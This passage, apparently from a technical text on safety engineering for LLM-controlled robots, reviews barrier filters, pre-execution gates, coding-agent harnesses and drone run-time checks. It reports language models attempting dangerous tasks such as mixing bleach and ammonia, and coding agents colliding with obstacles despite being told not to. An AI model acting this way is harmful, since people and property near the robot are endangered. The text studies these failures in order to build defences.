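A proof's assumptions are often easier to measure than its conclusion. The robot can compare its speed with the 3 m/s limit, its measured braking with the commanded value, and the age of the unsafe set with an expiry time. The icy-road controller of Wang and colleagues used measurements of this kind to recover from a wrong guess about friction.

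However, comparing commanded and measured braking only helps if it reveals a difference while the robot can still stop in time. On the wet floor, the h3 filter first commands gentle braking, which the robot can achieve, so the two don't differ until about d = 2.6. The alarm therefore comes half a metre too late, because the robot needed to start full braking by about d = 3.1 to stay outside the 0.5 m line.

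A short burst of full braking at d = 6 would solve this. If the robot measures a deceleration of only 1 m/s², it can keep braking and stop about 1.5 m from the glass. The test makes every approach slightly slower and less comfortable, but that seems worth it to avoid hitting a glass shelf.

### Keeping a backup controller

A backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to take the system out of the region from which the backup can still succeed. For the shelf robot, the backup is full braking, which must start before v²/4 exceeds d − 0.5.

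*Sim2CBF* (2026) builds the barrier with a program that simulates the backup's motion at each state and computes h from the result, so nobody has to write a formula for h. Engineers can change the model, the input limits or the set of failures without retraining anything. On the wet floor, they would replace 2 m/s² with 1 m/s² in the simulation, and the next value of h would reflect the longer stopping distance. The barrier is still only as good as the simulated model.

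*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a system that reduces how much has to be verified by having a small network, with two layers of 32 units, choose the robot's actions. A large model interprets the images and the instruction and sends the small network a short list of numbers. The small network also receives direct measurements, such as laser distances. Before deployment, a verifier marks the measurements for which the small network acts safely whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination can't cause an unsafe action there. For all other measurements, a run-time shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary.

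With the shield, FEARL had no safety violations in any of its simulated environments. However, the verifier guarantees only that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the marked region is wrong. Corsi and colleagues' bound on violations grows if the robot spends much of its time in a few states, a familiar problem with random samples.

### Gates before execution

A barrier that keeps an arm from hitting things doesn't make the task safe. In a test that Tom's Hardware describes, the company Robocurve asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to do tasks such as pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll, the two models attempted 158 of 160 trials, all of which an arm could do without a collision.

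SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, checks the command before anyone plans a movement:

1. A language model lists possible hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person whom the robot serves, along with any important facts it doesn't know.
2. A program matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written.
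3. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it, or defer it until a person has answered a question or added a template.

An authorized command gets a task safety contract, which contains invariants that must always hold, guards that must hold before a specific action, and abort conditions that stop the robot. For the shelf robot, an invariant could be d ≥ 0.5, and a guard could require a clear aisle before the robot sets off. A program checks the plan against the contract using the solver Z3, and a monitor checks again as the robot acts. After a violation, the monitor records the time, the action and the violated condition, and blocks all further actions.

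On 230 written tasks, SafeGate authorized 77 of the 83 safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorized none of the unsafe tasks, but only 43 of the safe ones. RoboGuard, which turns general safety rules into LTL formulas, authorized 39 of the unsafe tasks. Obi and colleagues wrote both the first templates and the benchmark, so the comparison may favour SafeGate. SafeGate asked for clarification in only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o with a single prompt. It also blocked every task in 30 simulated scenes, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that refuses everything would have scored as well. The paper reports on the physical robot only qualitatively.

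SafeGate would probably not detect that h1 is invalid. Its plan check tracks facts such as the robot's location, what it holds and which doors are open, but not braking distance. The monitor evaluates the invariants after each action, so if "drive to the shelf" is one action, it detects the violation once the robot is standing 0.25 m from the glass. SafeGate is useful against bad commands, but the robot still needs a valid filter for the movement itself.

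### Harnesses around coding agents

Some robots now run programs that a language model writes and revises during the task. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, tested such coding agents on 32 simulated tasks in which an arm must move an object without touching an obstacle. Although the prompt forbade contact and the agents mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning, they usually hit it.

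GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions in 62.5% of episodes without extra tools. With a library of stored skills and a trained grasping policy, it completed more tasks but avoided collisions in only 34.4% of episodes. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent replaying skills it had learned in scenes without obstacles.

SafeHarness moves the constraint from the prompt into a program. The agent proposes a route as a series of points. The program rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it carries, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then replan. If the arm gets stuck, it stops and the agent plans a new route from there. A second check looks for obstacles next to where the gripper will grasp or release the object.

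With these checks, GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions in 91.9% of episodes and completed 81.2% of the tasks. On a real arm, the older GPT-5.5 avoided collisions in 82.5% of 40 trials, compared with 45% without the checks. Xu and colleagues report a 23-point lead over the barrier filter AEGIS on the simulated tasks, but they compare with the version that can both shift and turn the hand. The lead is about 14 points over the version that only shifts the hand, which avoided more collisions.

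Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the harness tests only whether the route meets the obstacle, in a scene that cameras have measured approximately. It proves nothing about the motion. Like h1, the test uses positions but not speeds, which matters less for a slow arm than for a vehicle. The arm still disturbed an obstacle in about one episode in twelve.

### Run-time checks for drones

In *SAGE-LLM* (2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues have a language model choose manoeuvres for a simulated drone chasing another among obstacles. Because an instruction like "evade to the left" is imprecise, the program treats it as a cone of directions, for example 10 degrees to either side for precise tracking and 60 for an emergency. The program predicts the drone's position for the directions in the cone, then subtracts a safety margin from the smallest distance to any obstacle. If the result is positive,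 a trained controller continues the pursuit. Otherwise, a controller that relies on a language model steers the drone to safety.

The drone got through 92% of episodes without any danger. A separate test, in which obstacles stood in random places, shows what the check contributes:

| Version | Episodes without danger | Successful pursuits |
|---|---|---|
| Check and knowledge retrieval | 85% | 80% |
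| Check only | 90% | 55% |
| Knowledge retrieval only | 45% | 70% |
| Neither | 60% | 50% |

The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 episodes per version, so the difference between 85% and 90% means little, but the gain from the check is large enough to be believable.

Zhao and colleagues call the safety provable, but their theorem isn't true as stated. According to the theorem, if each of several barriers has a control law that satisfies its condition, then a weighted average of the control laws satisfies the condition for the same weighted average of the barriers. Suppose y falls at the rate 1 and x changes at the rate u. The input u = 1 keeps y + x from falling, and u = −1 keeps y − x from falling. With equal weights, the average barrier is y and the average input is 0. But y still falls under that input, even when y = 0, which violates the condition. In flight, averaging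 a control law that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can steer the aircraft straight into the obstacle.

The check used in the simulations measures distance at a predicted position and doesn't depend on this theorem. It also doesn't test whether the drone can still turn or stop in time. The results support using the check as an additional defence, but not as a certificate. The backup controller that takes over in an emergency is another weak point, because nobody has verified it.

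### What to record when accepting a certificate

"h3 verified" is too short to be useful. Someone may have proved only that a fully braking robot is safe, whereas the filter needs the CBF condition for a robot that follows a planner. Kim recommends stating the safe set, the domain and whether the claim is about continuous or sampled time, and checking that an allowed input exists throughout the domain. A record for the shelf robot could look like this:

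| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement proved | whenever h3 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 3, braking at 1.5 m/s² satisfies −v + (2v/3)·a ≥ −h3, in continuous time |
| Sign convention | h ≥ 0 means safe |
| Tool and version | Lean and its library, both with version numbers, and the axioms the proof uses |
| Tolerances | none; for other tools, δ, the numerical error and any region left out |
| Model assumptions | the brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s² without delay, the robot doesn't reverse, d starts at the front bumper, the shelf stands still |
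| Filter settings | α(h) = h, cycles per second, margin for the time step, response to a failed program, any slack |
| Who wrote the problem | the engineer responsible for the dynamics and limits, the language model and version that proposed h3 and the unsafe set, and the person who compared that set with the aisle |
| What voids it | less braking (a wet floor, worn tyres, a heavier load), speeds above 3 m/s, a moved shelf or sensor, a slower filter, any edit to the problem file |

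The statement takes one line to check. With a = 1.5, the left-hand side is 0, and −h3 is at most 0 wherever h3 is at least 0.

A checksum of the problem file will detect even a one-number edit, such as raising a braking limit from 2 to 3. Replacing the language model doesn't invalidate the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on what proposed h3. If the new model also writes new unsafe sets, each one must be compared with the room.

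The robot's software can also use the numbers in the record directly. If the brake test at 6 m measures a deceleration of 1 m/s² and the record requires 1.5 m/s², the robot should stop there and call someone.
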